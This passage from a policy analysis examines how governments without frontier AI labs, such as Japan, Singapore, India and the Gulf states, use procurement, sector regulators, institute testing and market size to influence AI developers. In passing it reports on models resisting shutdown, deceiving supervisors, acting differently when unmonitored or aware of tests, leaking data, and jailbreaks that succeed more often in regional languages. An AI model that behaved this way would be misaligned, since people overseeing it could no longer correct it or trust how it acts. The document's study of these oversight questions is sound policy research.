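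The framework also includes questions about self-preservation, resistance to shutdown and deception, such as an AI agent misleading the staff who supervise it. These questions go beyond the Japanese check sheet, which deals mainly with what a system produces. They are also hard for an agency to answer. Staff can test whether a chatbot gives correct advice about a driving licence, but they would need specialist help to find out whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that it is not being monitored. Much of the best evidence is likely to come from the developer's own tests.

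Anthropic warns investors in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing that advanced models could resist shutdown and show self-preserving behaviour (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*). An agency in Sydney could ask for the test results behind that warning, but to get them it would need to put the request in a tender or contract. Ward listed procurement guidance among the parts of the framework that his office still had to expand. Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency (2025) offers a contract template and model clauses for AI, which could supply some of the wording.

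Neither the Japanese nor the New South Wales system is known to have changed how a frontier developer trains, tests or releases a model. The published results show only how governments have organised themselves to ask for information. The OECD records that Japanese ministries have appointed chief AI officers, that the Digital Agency has opened an advice desk, and that the advisory board has reviewed quarterly reports since June 2025. A developer might still have answered a ministry's questions privately or adjusted a service without announcing it, and most of the current version of the Japanese system has been in force for only three months.

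### What Singapore, India and the Gulf governments buy

Estimates based on total public procurement can exaggerate a government's influence as a buyer of AI, because most of that money goes on things like roads, medicines and buildings. As an invented example, suppose a government buys goods and services worth 50 billion dollars a year, of which 3 billion goes on information technology and 200 million on AI projects. After paying for integrators, hardware and cloud hosting, it might spend 20 million on the use of frontier models. Developers would lose only that 20 million if the government stopped buying their models.

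More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services, use Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, according to Koh. The price and contract terms are not public. At 200 dollars a month each, 1,500 officers would bring in 3.6 million dollars a year. At ten times that rate, the total would be 36 million. Either sum would matter to a small supplier, but hardly to a company that could be valued at up to 2 trillion dollars.

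The Singapore government also invests in Anthropic through its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, which led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The round was much larger than GovTech's likely spending on coding tools, although GIC supplied only part of it. Koh mentions no safety conditions on the investment. GIC could raise safety as a shareholder, but a fund that invests for financial returns may not want to act as a regulator.

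In October 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with Singapore's digital ministry. The company promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models for safety and security, and the two sides agreed to cooperate on training and responsible adoption. Michael Sellitto, who leads Anthropic's policy work in the region, said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models, but that the company would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. Two senior Singaporean politicians had recently called for more international oversight and faster disclosure.

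Singapore obtained these promises without a new law, but Anthropic still decides what it shares and when. It is unclear whether government purchases produced the promises, since Singapore also offers Anthropic private customers such as DBS Bank and Grab, skilled staff, and a safety institute whose work the company says it values. A purchasing contract could turn the promise about incidents into an obligation with a deadline, at least for incidents affecting the systems the government buys.

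There is less public information about India and the Gulf, and it is unclear how much their governments pay frontier developers or whether any contract gives them access to test results, notice of model changes or a right to audit. India's voluntary guidelines set no purchasing conditions like Japan's. In the United Arab Emirates, the terms of a contract for an AI model may depend on the country's much larger bargain with the United States. A government that hopes for more investment from American technology companies may hesitate to refuse their software over a missing safety report.

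### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, a very large buyer, designated the frontier developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about terms. The label can exclude a company from defence work. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), but the government refused to accept any restrictions.

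On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

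The dispute suggests that a frontier developer will sometimes risk losing a very large customer over terms it considers important. If the Pentagon could not get its way through purchasing power, a small foreign ministry should not expect to either. The Pentagon could also punish the company in ways that an ordinary customer cannot.

But the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use Anthropic's model, while a ministry with a safety condition wants more testing or disclosure. Anthropic might accept a request for test results even though it refused to drop its limits on weapons and surveillance. Such a request would take staff time and might reveal trade secrets, but it would not require the company to permit a use it opposes. The case also involves only one developer, and a less cautious company might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

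The court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any government that rents a model has a similar problem, because the developer can alter the model after the contract begins. Version disclosure and retesting help a government notice such changes, but to prevent them it would need a contractual right to a fixed version or a copy of the model to run itself.

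### How far purchasing can go

Purchasing is one of the easier ways for a state without frontier AI labs to start influencing foreign developers. The Japanese government needed no new statute to issue a guideline telling its officials what to ask suppliers. After about a year, it revised the guideline and extended the detailed rules to speech and images. Legislatures seldom revise laws that quickly. However, trade agreements may limit which purchasing rules a government can adopt.

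Other buyers can also copy a government's requirements. Japan expects its independent administrative agencies to follow the guideline and hopes that local governments will use it as a reference. Hamamoto recommends it to private companies as a free template for their own purchases. He has a commercial interest because he works for a company that sells AI services, but the advice is plausible, since a firm without AI specialists can save a lot of work by copying the government's list. Each firm that does so adds to the shared demand on developers, and governments could add more by buying jointly.

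Weak monitoring seriously weakens purchasing conditions, because a supplier has little reason to worry about a contract clause if the agency rarely notices when something goes wrong. About 90 percent of Japanese government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, and a Digital Agency survey found no reported risk incidents, according to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027*. The systems may have worked well or officials may have caught the errors, but since these models are known to produce false statements, staff may also have missed some incidents or not considered them serious enough to report.

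Even good monitoring of purchased systems would miss harms that occur elsewhere. Koh mentions an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian healthcare database in June 2026, which became public only when the prime minister disclosed it in September. A reporting clause in a state government's chatbot contract would not normally cover an attack on somebody else's database. A government could require bidders to report serious incidents anywhere in the world, but a developer would be more likely to resist such a broad demand.

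Governments can reduce lock-in more easily. The Japanese check sheet recommends standard interfaces and a software layer that lets a ministry replace one model with another. Being able to switch saves money when prices rise and makes a threat to leave more believable. A coding tool may be easier to replace than a model built into a benefits system, because the code that officers have written still works after they change tools. But staff get used to a product, and being able to switch is of little use if all the leading developers refuse the same condition.

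Agencies may be least likely to enforce conditions on products they badly want. Japan's guideline promotes the use of AI as well as managing its risks, and tells ministries to introduce low-risk systems quickly. The chief AI officer is responsible for both encouraging adoption and deciding whether a project is high-risk. An officer may be reluctant to cancel a popular system that is ready to launch, even if the developer won't explain how it trained the model.

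New South Wales gives agencies less freedom to excuse themselves, because its framework calculates the risk level and a separate committee reviews the most serious cases. A government could go further and let such a committee block a purchase when a developer fails to supply essential evidence, but ministers would have to accept that their staff might sometimes go without the best model.

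## Sector regulators and their use of institute findings

AI institutes can test a model but usually cannot make anyone act on the result. Sector regulators, which have legal powers over one industry, could make companies in that industry do so. When a ministry turns down a model, the developer loses one contract, but a financial supervisor can affect every bank in the country because each needs a licence to operate.

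Acting on a fault that an institute finds in a model takes a series of separate decisions. The supervisor has to instruct the banks that use the model, and the banks then have to either press the developer to fix it or change supplier. In most countries, nobody has a legal duty to make the decisions between the institute's finding and the banks' response.

| Step | Who decides | What obliges them to act |
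|---|---|---|
| The institute gets access to the model | The developer, unless the model is already on sale or free to download | Outside the EU, usually nothing |
| The institute tests the model and finds a fault | The institute | Its mandate to study models |
| The finding reaches the supervisor | The institute, within any confidentiality terms it has accepted | Usually nothing |
| The supervisor judges whether the finding matters for banks | The supervisor | Only its general duty to keep banks safe |
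| The supervisor instructs the banks | The supervisor | Nothing specific, though it has the power |
| The banks press or drop their supplier | Each bank | The fear of trouble with its supervisor |
| The developer changes something | The developer | Its contracts and the revenue at stake |

### Access to the models

Singapore has sought access by agreement. On June 12, 2026, IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding to jointly develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, including ones for AI agents and multilingual safety. They will also exchange research findings and may share them with other organisations where appropriate, according to TechNode Global. The memorandum would allow IMDA to tell a bank supervisor about a problem but would not require it to.

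The commitment on frontier models is weaker. IMDA, Singapore's AI institute and Microsoft will explore how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to such models for safety and security tests, and will write a white paper about this. Lee (2026) points out in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer. IMDA replied that Microsoft has its own model and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud. A cloud company can let testers use those models as ordinary customers do, but it would probably need the developer's consent to provide a version without safeguards.

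Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with Singapore is more direct because Anthropic builds the models it has promised to discuss, although the company has said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. According to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026), the promised technical exchanges will cover evaluation, testing standards and incident response. The agreement builds on earlier cooperation (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). Since 2023 Anthropic has worked with Singapore institutions on safety, including a project that probed its models for weaknesses in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. In the week of the signing, it also held a session with Singapore's institute to train government and civil society experts in evaluating models.

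Other governments have similar agreements. Anthropic signed one with Korea's science ministry in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In its agreement with Australia, Anthropic promised to share findings on emerging capabilities and risks and to take part in joint evaluations with the Australian institute. This commitment is somewhat firmer on paper than "technical exchanges", although the company still decides which findings to share.

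The American and British institutes have a considerable advantage. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to give them models to test before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, so the institutes can find a fault before any bank installs the model. Singapore's institute will normally get a new Anthropic model at the same time as customers.

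A legal right to access may not solve this quickly. Constantin reports that the European AI Office has struggled to use its powers to get access to frontier models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought control over what outside reviewers publish, according to a Reuters report that Constantin cites. If an institute accepted such terms without an exception for regulators, it could find a serious fault and be unable to warn the banks' supervisor.

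An institute can test for many of the faults a bank supervisor cares about without special access to the model. It can buy access like any other customer and test the model on the kind of work that banks give it.

### What the institutes have tested together

Institutes in several countries have begun to share this work. Singapore and Japan led a test of how safely models respond in ten languages and announced the results on February 11, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, on its Moonshot platform with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Another AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*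 (2026) reports that Japan's institute translated a set of safety questions into ten languages and compared human and automated judgments of the Japanese answers.

The participating countries had unequal control over the testing. Kenya's team annotated and analyzed the Kiswahili answers, but it worked from Singapore's results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds no record that Kenya chose the models, had direct access to them or had a right to repeat the test. A Kenyan regulator that doubted a result would have to ask Singapore, or download the models and redo the testing.

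A later joint exercise tested agents, focusing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants translated English test material into eight other languages. Singapore again ran the main tests, while France and Korea tried their own variations (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). This time the institutes used two AI judges to see how much automated scores depend on the judge.

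Singapore also organised a red-teaming challenge across nine countries and ten Asia-Pacific languages. Testers got past the safeguards more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). This finding would be useful to a bank that serves customers in Thai or Malay and to the bank's supervisor.

It is unclear whether any developer changed a model because of these exercises. Google and Mistral could not have altered the copies that people had already downloaded. If a later version refused harmful requests in Malay more reliably, an outsider could hardly tell whether the joint test was the reason, because developers also have commercial reasons to improve their models in widely spoken languages.

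The most useful of the tests for a bank supervisor dates from June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore and Korea institutes gave three models twelve routine office tasks, without attacking the models or trying to trick them into revealing secrets. In one task, an agent schedules a meeting with a partner company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. Its notes mention that its own company might sue the partner, and the agent fails if it passes this on. In another, the agent processes a refund for a customer whose file contains an internal risk flag, and must follow the special procedure for such customers without revealing the flag.

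Each institute designed six of the tasks and built its own test environment for all twelve. Each ran every model ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model simulated the human user and graded the results against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent had put a password in an email.

| Model | Leak-free runs, Singapore's six tasks | Leak-free runs, Korea's six tasks | Runs both correct and leak-free, all tasks |
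|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed weights) | 54% | 43% | 18% |
| B (closed weights) | 99% | 57% | 40% |
| C (open weights) | 51% | 37% | 22% |

These percentages combine both institutes' runs, and "leak-free" means the agent met every applicable data-handling criterion. The agents did everything right in only 189 of the 703 runs they completed, or 27 percent. They often finished the job but mishandled data, so a bank that checked only whether its agent finished the job could miss the problem.

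Model B's results show why a single safety score can mislead. The model was almost perfect on Singapore's tasks, which covered customer service, personnel files and meetings. It mishandled data in more than 40% of runs on Korea's tasks, which included security reports and moving software settings into a public repository. A bank might reasonably trust it to process refunds but not to work on its source code.

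The result also depends on how the testers set up the agent. On Singapore's six tasks, model B was fully correct and leak-free in 58 percent of Singapore's runs but 35 percent of Korea's. Baek and colleagues also found errors in the automated grading, and some agents behaved as though they knew they were in a simulation. A developer could therefore dispute a finding in good faith, and a supervisor would be unwise to ban a model based on one test.

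The most serious obstacle for a supervisor is that the published results identify the models only as A, B and C. A central bank official who concluded from the report that model A was too careless for banks would still not know which company to ask about. The institutes know and could tell the supervisor privately.

### Why banks follow guidance

A supervisor that decides to act often needs no new law. A bank has reason to treat "should" in a supervisor's letter as more than the suggestion it would be in a ministry's advice to the general public, because an inspector may ask about the letter at the next meeting and the supervisor can restrict the bank's business.

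In Schwab and colleagues' count of AI rules, financial services account for 21 provisions, more than any other sector. These provisions are spread across five documents from India, Israel, Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All five documents are soft law, meaning official guidance that creates no statutory duty. Yet the researchers class 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable soft law, because the bodies that issued them have enforcement powers. The count does not measure how often those bodies have used these powers.

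The clearest example is the UAE central bank's 2026 guidance note on consumer protection. An expert who reviewed the study's findings said the note is binding in practice, because a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A bank that uses an American model needs evidence from the developer, or from the cloud company that provides the model, for the yearly outside review of its AI suppliers' cybersecurity.

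A frontier developer would probably send every bank in Abu Dhabi the same independent security report. That would be a change in documentation, and the report would cover only security. A model could pass a cybersecurity review and still readily disclose one customer's account details to another.

Under Korea's financial guidelines, also from 2026, financial companies should report to the supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. Including incidents that "may occur" is unusual, because most reporting rules apply only after some harm. But the guidelines are voluntary and set no deadline in hours and no penalty. A Korean bank has reason to take them seriously because of who wrote them, though probably less reason than an Emirati bank whose licence depends on its answer.

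India is at an earlier stage. A committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India produced the FREE-AI report in 2025. Its recommendations include red-teaming and independent audits of AI in finance, which would give banks specific things to request from their suppliers. Schwab and colleagues count none of the report's provisions as enforceable because the committee's advice is not binding. The Reserve Bank could quickly make the recommendations binding by issuing them as instructions to the banks it licenses.

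The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both the country's central bank and its financial supervisor, consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk in November 2025. Schwab and colleagues, whose count ends on July 30, 2026, include no Singaporean document in their financial group. The guidelines may still have been a draft then, or they may not have met the study's requirement that documents specifically address general-purpose AI or its risks. DBS Bank is already an Anthropic customer, so anything the Authority expects of banks' AI suppliers could soon concern a frontier developer.

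Guidance can also change behaviour outside finance. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies at first resisted a recommendation on AI transparency from Chile's consumer agency, but that chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The websites' owners could probably make this change themselves by editing a greeting or an instruction.

Of the 97 provisions that Schwab and colleagues find in sector-specific documents, only four call for an evaluation of the model itself. Three come from Singapore's health authorities and one from Britain's competition authority, and none is enforceable. All the enforceable provisions concern systems already running inside organisations the regulator supervises.

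This division exists because a regulator has power over the bank but not the developer. The regulator could still require banks to use models that have undergone a model-level test, for example by allowing only models whose developers have disclosed leak rates for standard tasks. But it would then have to decide what to do if no leading developer disclosed those rates.

### From a finding to an instruction

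The law rarely says who must pass an institute's findings to a supervisor with the power to make banks respond. An institute that finds a fault in a model used by banks can publish it, contact the central bank or leave it for the next annual report. Schwab and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing systemic risk require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority, and Singapore's provisions expressly do not require it. None of the evaluation bodies in their sample is responsible for monitoring breaches of AI prohibitions.

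Informal contact may be enough in an obvious emergency. In a small state such as Singapore, the officials probably know each other, and no supervisor would ignore credible news that bank customers were about to lose their savings.

Events in April 2026 support this view. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers. That month, according to Lee, the European Central Bank tried to work out how the model could affect financial institutions. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency told firms to patch serious software flaws and to require more than a password at login.

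Financial authorities can act within weeks, even without a specific AI law requiring it. In this case, however, the developer chose to announce the information, and the finding was dramatic enough to reach the heads of central banks on its own. An institute's report that an agent sometimes emails the wrong attachment would take longer to reach them.

The authorities warned banks about the danger and told firms to improve their defences. This was sensible because most of the danger came from attackers who might get hold of such a model, and a bank could not reduce it by changing its own AI supplier. A supervisor has much more influence over a developer when the fault lies in a product that banks are paying for.

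### A leak in a model that several banks use

A hypothetical case shows where such a finding could stall. Five banks in a state without a frontier developer rent the same foreign model for agents that answer customers' messages. The country's AI institute builds a mock bank around the model, and a tester poses as a customer's accountant and asks about the customer's recent payments. The agent reveals them in 24 of 200 attempts (12 percent).

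The institute tells the developer first, as is usual with security flaws, so that criminals do not learn of the problem before there is a remedy. If the developer fixes the model within a few weeks, the supervisor does not need to act. But the developer may reply that the banks should not have given the agent so much access, and the institute cannot make it do more.

The institute now has to decide whether to tell the central bank. None of the usual reporting rules applies, because no real customer's data has leaked, no service has failed and there has been no suspicious payment. The banks cannot report the fault because they don't know about it. Korea's guidelines come closest to covering the case, since an incident that "may occur" is enough, but a Korean bank would first have to hear of the finding and then judge that it could become systemic.

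If the institute does call the central bank, officials there need to know which banks use the model, and they may have no list. A bank that bought its chatbot from a local software firm may not know which model it runs on. Schwab and colleagues mention one provision that directs a supervisor to build an overall picture of the AI used by the firms it oversees, but this depends on voluntary reports.

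The officials also have to decide whether a leak in a mock bank matters for real ones. To find out, they instruct all five banks to repeat the institute's test on their own systems. Two banks have no leaks, because their agents can open only the records of the customer who has logged in. In the other three, the agent leaks data in 3, 8 and 11 percent of attempts.

If each of the three banks receives 100 such false requests a month, together they will leak 22 customers' payments. Each bank sees only its own leaks and may blame bad luck or a poorly written instruction. Only the central bank can see that all three use the same model. Schwab and colleagues found no rule in their sample that requires an authority to combine reports about different AI models and look for shared failures, although some financial rules on operational resilience require firms to look for common causes among their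 own incidents.

The central bank tells the three banks to fix the fault within a month. They copy the other two banks and restrict which records the agent can open. This takes a few days and makes customers much safer, without the developer having to change anything.

A supervisor that wanted more could instruct the banks to ask their supplier for the cause of the leak, test results for a corrected version and notice of future updates. The banks would then share one request, with a deadline from their regulator. The developer might send a document or offer these banks a stricter setting. It might also correct the model for everyone, particularly if it sells the same product to much larger banks elsewhere that would be alarmed by the finding. In that case, the evidence would probably have influenced the developer more than the threat did.

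Ordering the banks to drop the model would be a stronger threat, but a risky one. The banks would need months to move their systems, and if only one good alternative exists, all five would end up dependent on it. The alternative might also leak more. In the Singapore and Korea test, model B leaked less than either of the other models on both institutes' tasks. A careful supervisor would compare the replacements first, and the developer can guess that the supervisor will hesitate.

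If the institute had instead found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that it resisted being shut down, the central bank could not easily have told banks to drop a chatbot that uses it. The central bank's job is to protect depositors and keep the financial system stable, and dropping the chatbot would not make the banks or their customers any safer.

### Supplying the missing trigger

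Governments could fix much of the chain without creating a new regulator. The most direct fix would be to require the institute to inform a sector regulator, within a fixed number of days, when it finds a serious fault in a model that firms in the sector use. The regulator would then have to decide whether to act and record its decision and reasons, even if it chose to do nothing.

Some countries have already adapted old reporting duties to AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India's computer emergency response team lists AI-assisted attacks among the events that firms must report within six hours. Taiwan's 2026 risk framework gives regulators in each sector the ongoing task of classifying AI risks. A rule making an institute's finding a reportable event would fit any of these arrangements.

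The supervisor would also need a register of the models and versions that banks depend on, including those built into other suppliers' products. Banks in many countries already keep records of important outside suppliers, so this would add a few fields to an existing form. The institutes would have to identify for supervisors the models behind labels such as "model A", in confidence if necessary.

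The case against a compulsory duty to inform regulators is that developers might stop cooperating. Singapore's arrangements with Microsoft and Anthropic are voluntary. A company that expects every fault it discusses to lead to regulators instructing its customers may discuss fewer of them, and a small state would find it hard to get that information elsewhere. India has chosen leniency for a similar reason. Its guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents with no threat of penalty, and the FREE-AI committee recommends tolerance towards financial firms that report problems promptly and in good faith.

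A narrower duty that applied only to tests of models already on sale would avoid part of this problem, since an institute can run those tests without the developer's help. Anthropic or Microsoft could then show Singapore an unreleased model, or discuss an awkward result, without automatically involving the central bank. The duty would have covered the Singapore and Korea data-leakage test, because the institutes reached all three models through the kind of programming interfaces ordinary customers use. But the duty would not cover findings that depend on a version without safeguards, such as most evidence about weapons and cyberattacks.

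## Whether Singapore, India and the Gulf are large enough markets

A bank supervisor can order every bank in the country to stop using a model, but the developer may decide it can do without those banks. Its decision will depend on how much it earns in the country and how much the state is asking for. A developer may be willing to run another set of tests for a market that is too small to justify retraining a model.

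### Conditions for a Brussels effect

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether companies would apply the EU's planned AI rules to products they sell elsewhere. Building on the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, they identified five conditions that make this more likely:

- The market is large enough that companies comply instead of leaving, and those companies also sell in other countries.
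- The rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect, since otherwise they have nothing to spread.
- The regulator can write workable rules and enforce them.
- Demand is fairly inelastic, meaning that customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or less useful.
- Separate versions cost a lot to build and maintain.

The last condition depends on how early in development the versions have to diverge. Changing a fundamental feature near the start, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", may leave a company maintaining two sets of technology, while only adding a label to the finished product does not.

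Singapore has capable regulators, but most of its AI rules are voluntary, so it has few strict requirements that could spread. India has a huge population, but its guidelines are just as voluntary. The Emirati central bank can enforce what it asks for, but in a much smaller market.

Demand is harder to judge, because customers may need AI without needing any particular developer's model. Chinese companies offer cheaper open-weight models, and the American coding company Cursor used one as the base for a model of its own, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. If a rule makes a rented model worse, some customers will switch to these alternatives and the market at stake will shrink. But the alternatives also make a ban less painful for the state, so a developer has more reason to believe the state would impose one.

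Siegmann and Anderljung expected European rules to spread through products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and various government applications, whose markets tend to be regional. That is discouraging for states without frontier developers, because banks and public agencies are the customers these states can influence most easily.

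The two researchers wrote about a draft law in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. But they expected that developers of general-purpose models might follow some EU rules everywhere, so that products built on those models would comply by default. They don't say how large a market must be to have this effect, and the size needed depends on what a state demands of developers.

### The developer's choice as a formula

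Suppose a state threatens to block a model unless the developer changes it. Let A be the cost of making the change worldwide, and L the cost of a local variant that would also satisfy the state. R is the yearly profit the developer would lose if it had to leave the market. S is the part of that profit it would recover by using the freed computing capacity to serve customers elsewhere. Finally, p is the chance that the state enforces the restriction and keeps it in place. A model-wide change is worth making only if:

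A < L and A < p × (R − S)

If L is lower than A, the state gets at most a local variant. If both exceed p × (R − S), the developer refuses and accepts the risk. Under voluntary guidance p is zero, so by this calculation the developer gains nothing by complying, although it may still cooperate to please customers or build goodwill.

A concession can also encourage other governments to make demands. If C is the expected cost of this precedent, the second condition becomes A + C < p × (R − S). A developer may therefore refuse a change that would itself cost little. C is small when other governments would accept the same change, and large when each would want a different one.

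C is smallest when the developer already does what the state asks, for example because the EU requires it. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that once companies apply EU rules to their products abroad, other countries can pass the same rules into law without adding much to the companies' burden. A small state that copies an existing requirement is therefore likely to get compliance, but it may gain little beyond the power to enforce the requirement on its own.

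### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, 1 percent of which ($500 million) comes from the state making the demand. At a 50 percent margin, its profit from that state, R, is $250 million. The developer recovers 60 percent of that profit elsewhere, so S is $150 million and a ban would cost it $100 million a year. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is $50 million a year.

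The costs of three possible demands are illustrative too.

| Demand | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safety tests in two languages | 20,000 prompts, at $50 each to write, run and grade | $1 million |
| A local filter | Ten engineers at $500,000 each, plus $5 million to run it for a year | $10 million |
| A one-week delay to a global release | The new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, at a 50 percent margin | About $48 million |

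The developer would run the tests, which cost a fiftieth of what it stands to lose. It could also afford the filter, but the filter would protect only users in that market.

The developer can just about afford a week's delay, but it can avoid most of the cost by launching on time everywhere else and a week later in that one state, which would cost it about $500,000. A is then almost a hundred times L, and only the state's own people have to wait. The state could try to prevent this by refusing any model that went on sale elsewhere before passing its tests, but it might then have to do without the best models permanently.

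Even with the gap closed, a delay is expensive for a developer. Each week of waiting loses it money across its whole business, so the cost grows with the company. Total revenue and margin therefore cancel out of the comparison, and the smallest market share that justifies a week's delay is 0.10 ÷ (52 × 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.96 percent. A four-week delay would require almost 4 percent. Tests cost roughly the same whatever the developer's size, so they become easier to obtain as developers grow.

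The 10 percent assumption may be too low for a company racing its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its releases unless the whole industry does. A rule that held back every leading developer for the same week would hurt each of them much less than a rule that held back only one.

Small states have their best chance of a model-wide change when repairing the model is cheaper than working around the problem. In the earlier example of a Singapore water company, the rented model refused harmful requests less reliably in Tamil. If extra safety training could fix this for $4 million, while a filter for Singapore would cost $10 million, the cost of the model-wide fix (A) is now below both the cost of the local filter (L) and the expected loss. The developer would therefore improve the model for Tamil speakers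 everywhere. The improvement may also win customers in India, which would reduce its net cost.

The state's legal powers also matter, because a rule puts at risk only the sales it covers. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that the EU's requirements for high-risk systems would apply to 5 to 15 percent of its AI market. If a rule in the example covered the same share of sales, the expected loss would fall from $50 million to between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. The developer would still pay for the tests but not for the filter. A supervisor that can regulate only banks is in roughly this position.

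### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares, and figures from its accounts can replace some of these assumptions. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year, compared with $50 billion in the example. Sacra estimates that the yearly rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

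About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). But Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude took place outside the United States, and that people in Singapore, South Korea and Australia used it more per head than Americans did.

Consumers account for only part of the revenue. Sacra calculates that subscriptions, including some business plans, brought in 21 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and metered use brought in the rest. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months supplied 74 percent of revenue. A government estimating its country's commercial weight should therefore count large corporate customers before chatbot users.

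R is the revenue from a market minus only the costs that a developer would avoid by leaving it. If Anthropic left Singapore, it would still have to pay for research, training and most of its staff, so its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter does not mean that it has no profit to lose there.

Anthropic's computing costs give a rough guide to its margin on an extra customer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that they took 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter, and Sacra's figures imply 58 percent in the third. Anthropic therefore kept between 42 and 52 percent of revenue after paying for computing. The margin on an extra customer should be higher, because these costs include training.

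Sales through cloud companies lower the margin. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as revenue, including the cloud company's share, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Eastmoney reports that such partners handled about 47 percent of sales in 2025. If they kept a fifth of that revenue, for example, Anthropic's margin would fall by about nine percentage points. An overall margin of 40 to 60 percent seems reasonable.

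The share of profit a developer could recover elsewhere depends on whether computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The company also spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter. A company in that position could move machines from Singaporean customers to American ones, or rent fewer machines, and lose little.

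The shortage of computing capacity may not last. When Almazora wrote in September, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing, and it must pay about 80 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. By November, its commitments of all kinds had reached $895.4 billion. If demand fell short, the company would be paying for idle machines and could not easily replace customers it lost in India or the Gulf. These states would then have more influence over developers than they do while demand is high.

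### Estimates for the three markets

Eastmoney's report does not break revenue down by country, so any figure for a single market is an estimate. A simple method is to divide the foreign third of Anthropic's revenue in proportion to GDP. Excluding China, where Anthropic does not offer its models, the economies outside the United States produce roughly $67 trillion a year. India accounts for about $4 trillion, the six Gulf monarchies together for $2.2 trillion and Singapore for $0.6 trillion, so their shares of Anthropic's revenue would be about 2 percent, 1.1 percent and 0.3 percent.

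The shares for India and the Gulf could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Singapore's could be too low by more than that, because people there use Claude so heavily. If Singapore spent as much per head as the United States, its share would be about 1.2 percent.

The table applies these ranges to revenue of $68 billion a year. The third column keeps the margin, recovery and enforcement assumptions from the worked example. The last column also varies these assumptions, from a 40 percent margin, 80 percent recovery and a p of 0.2 to a 60 percent margin, 20 percent recovery and a p of 0.8.

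| Market | Share of revenue | Expected yearly loss, example's assumptions | Expected yearly loss, widest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.3–1.2% | $20–82 million | $3–310 million |
| Gulf states together | 0.5–2% | $34–136 million | $5–520 million |
| India | 1–4% | $68–272 million | $11 million–$1.0 billion |

Even the smallest figure would cover the cost of a set of language tests, and the figures in the middle column would cover the cost of a filter in all three markets. A one-week delay to a global release would cost this company about $65 million, and only the Indian range is entirely above that amount.

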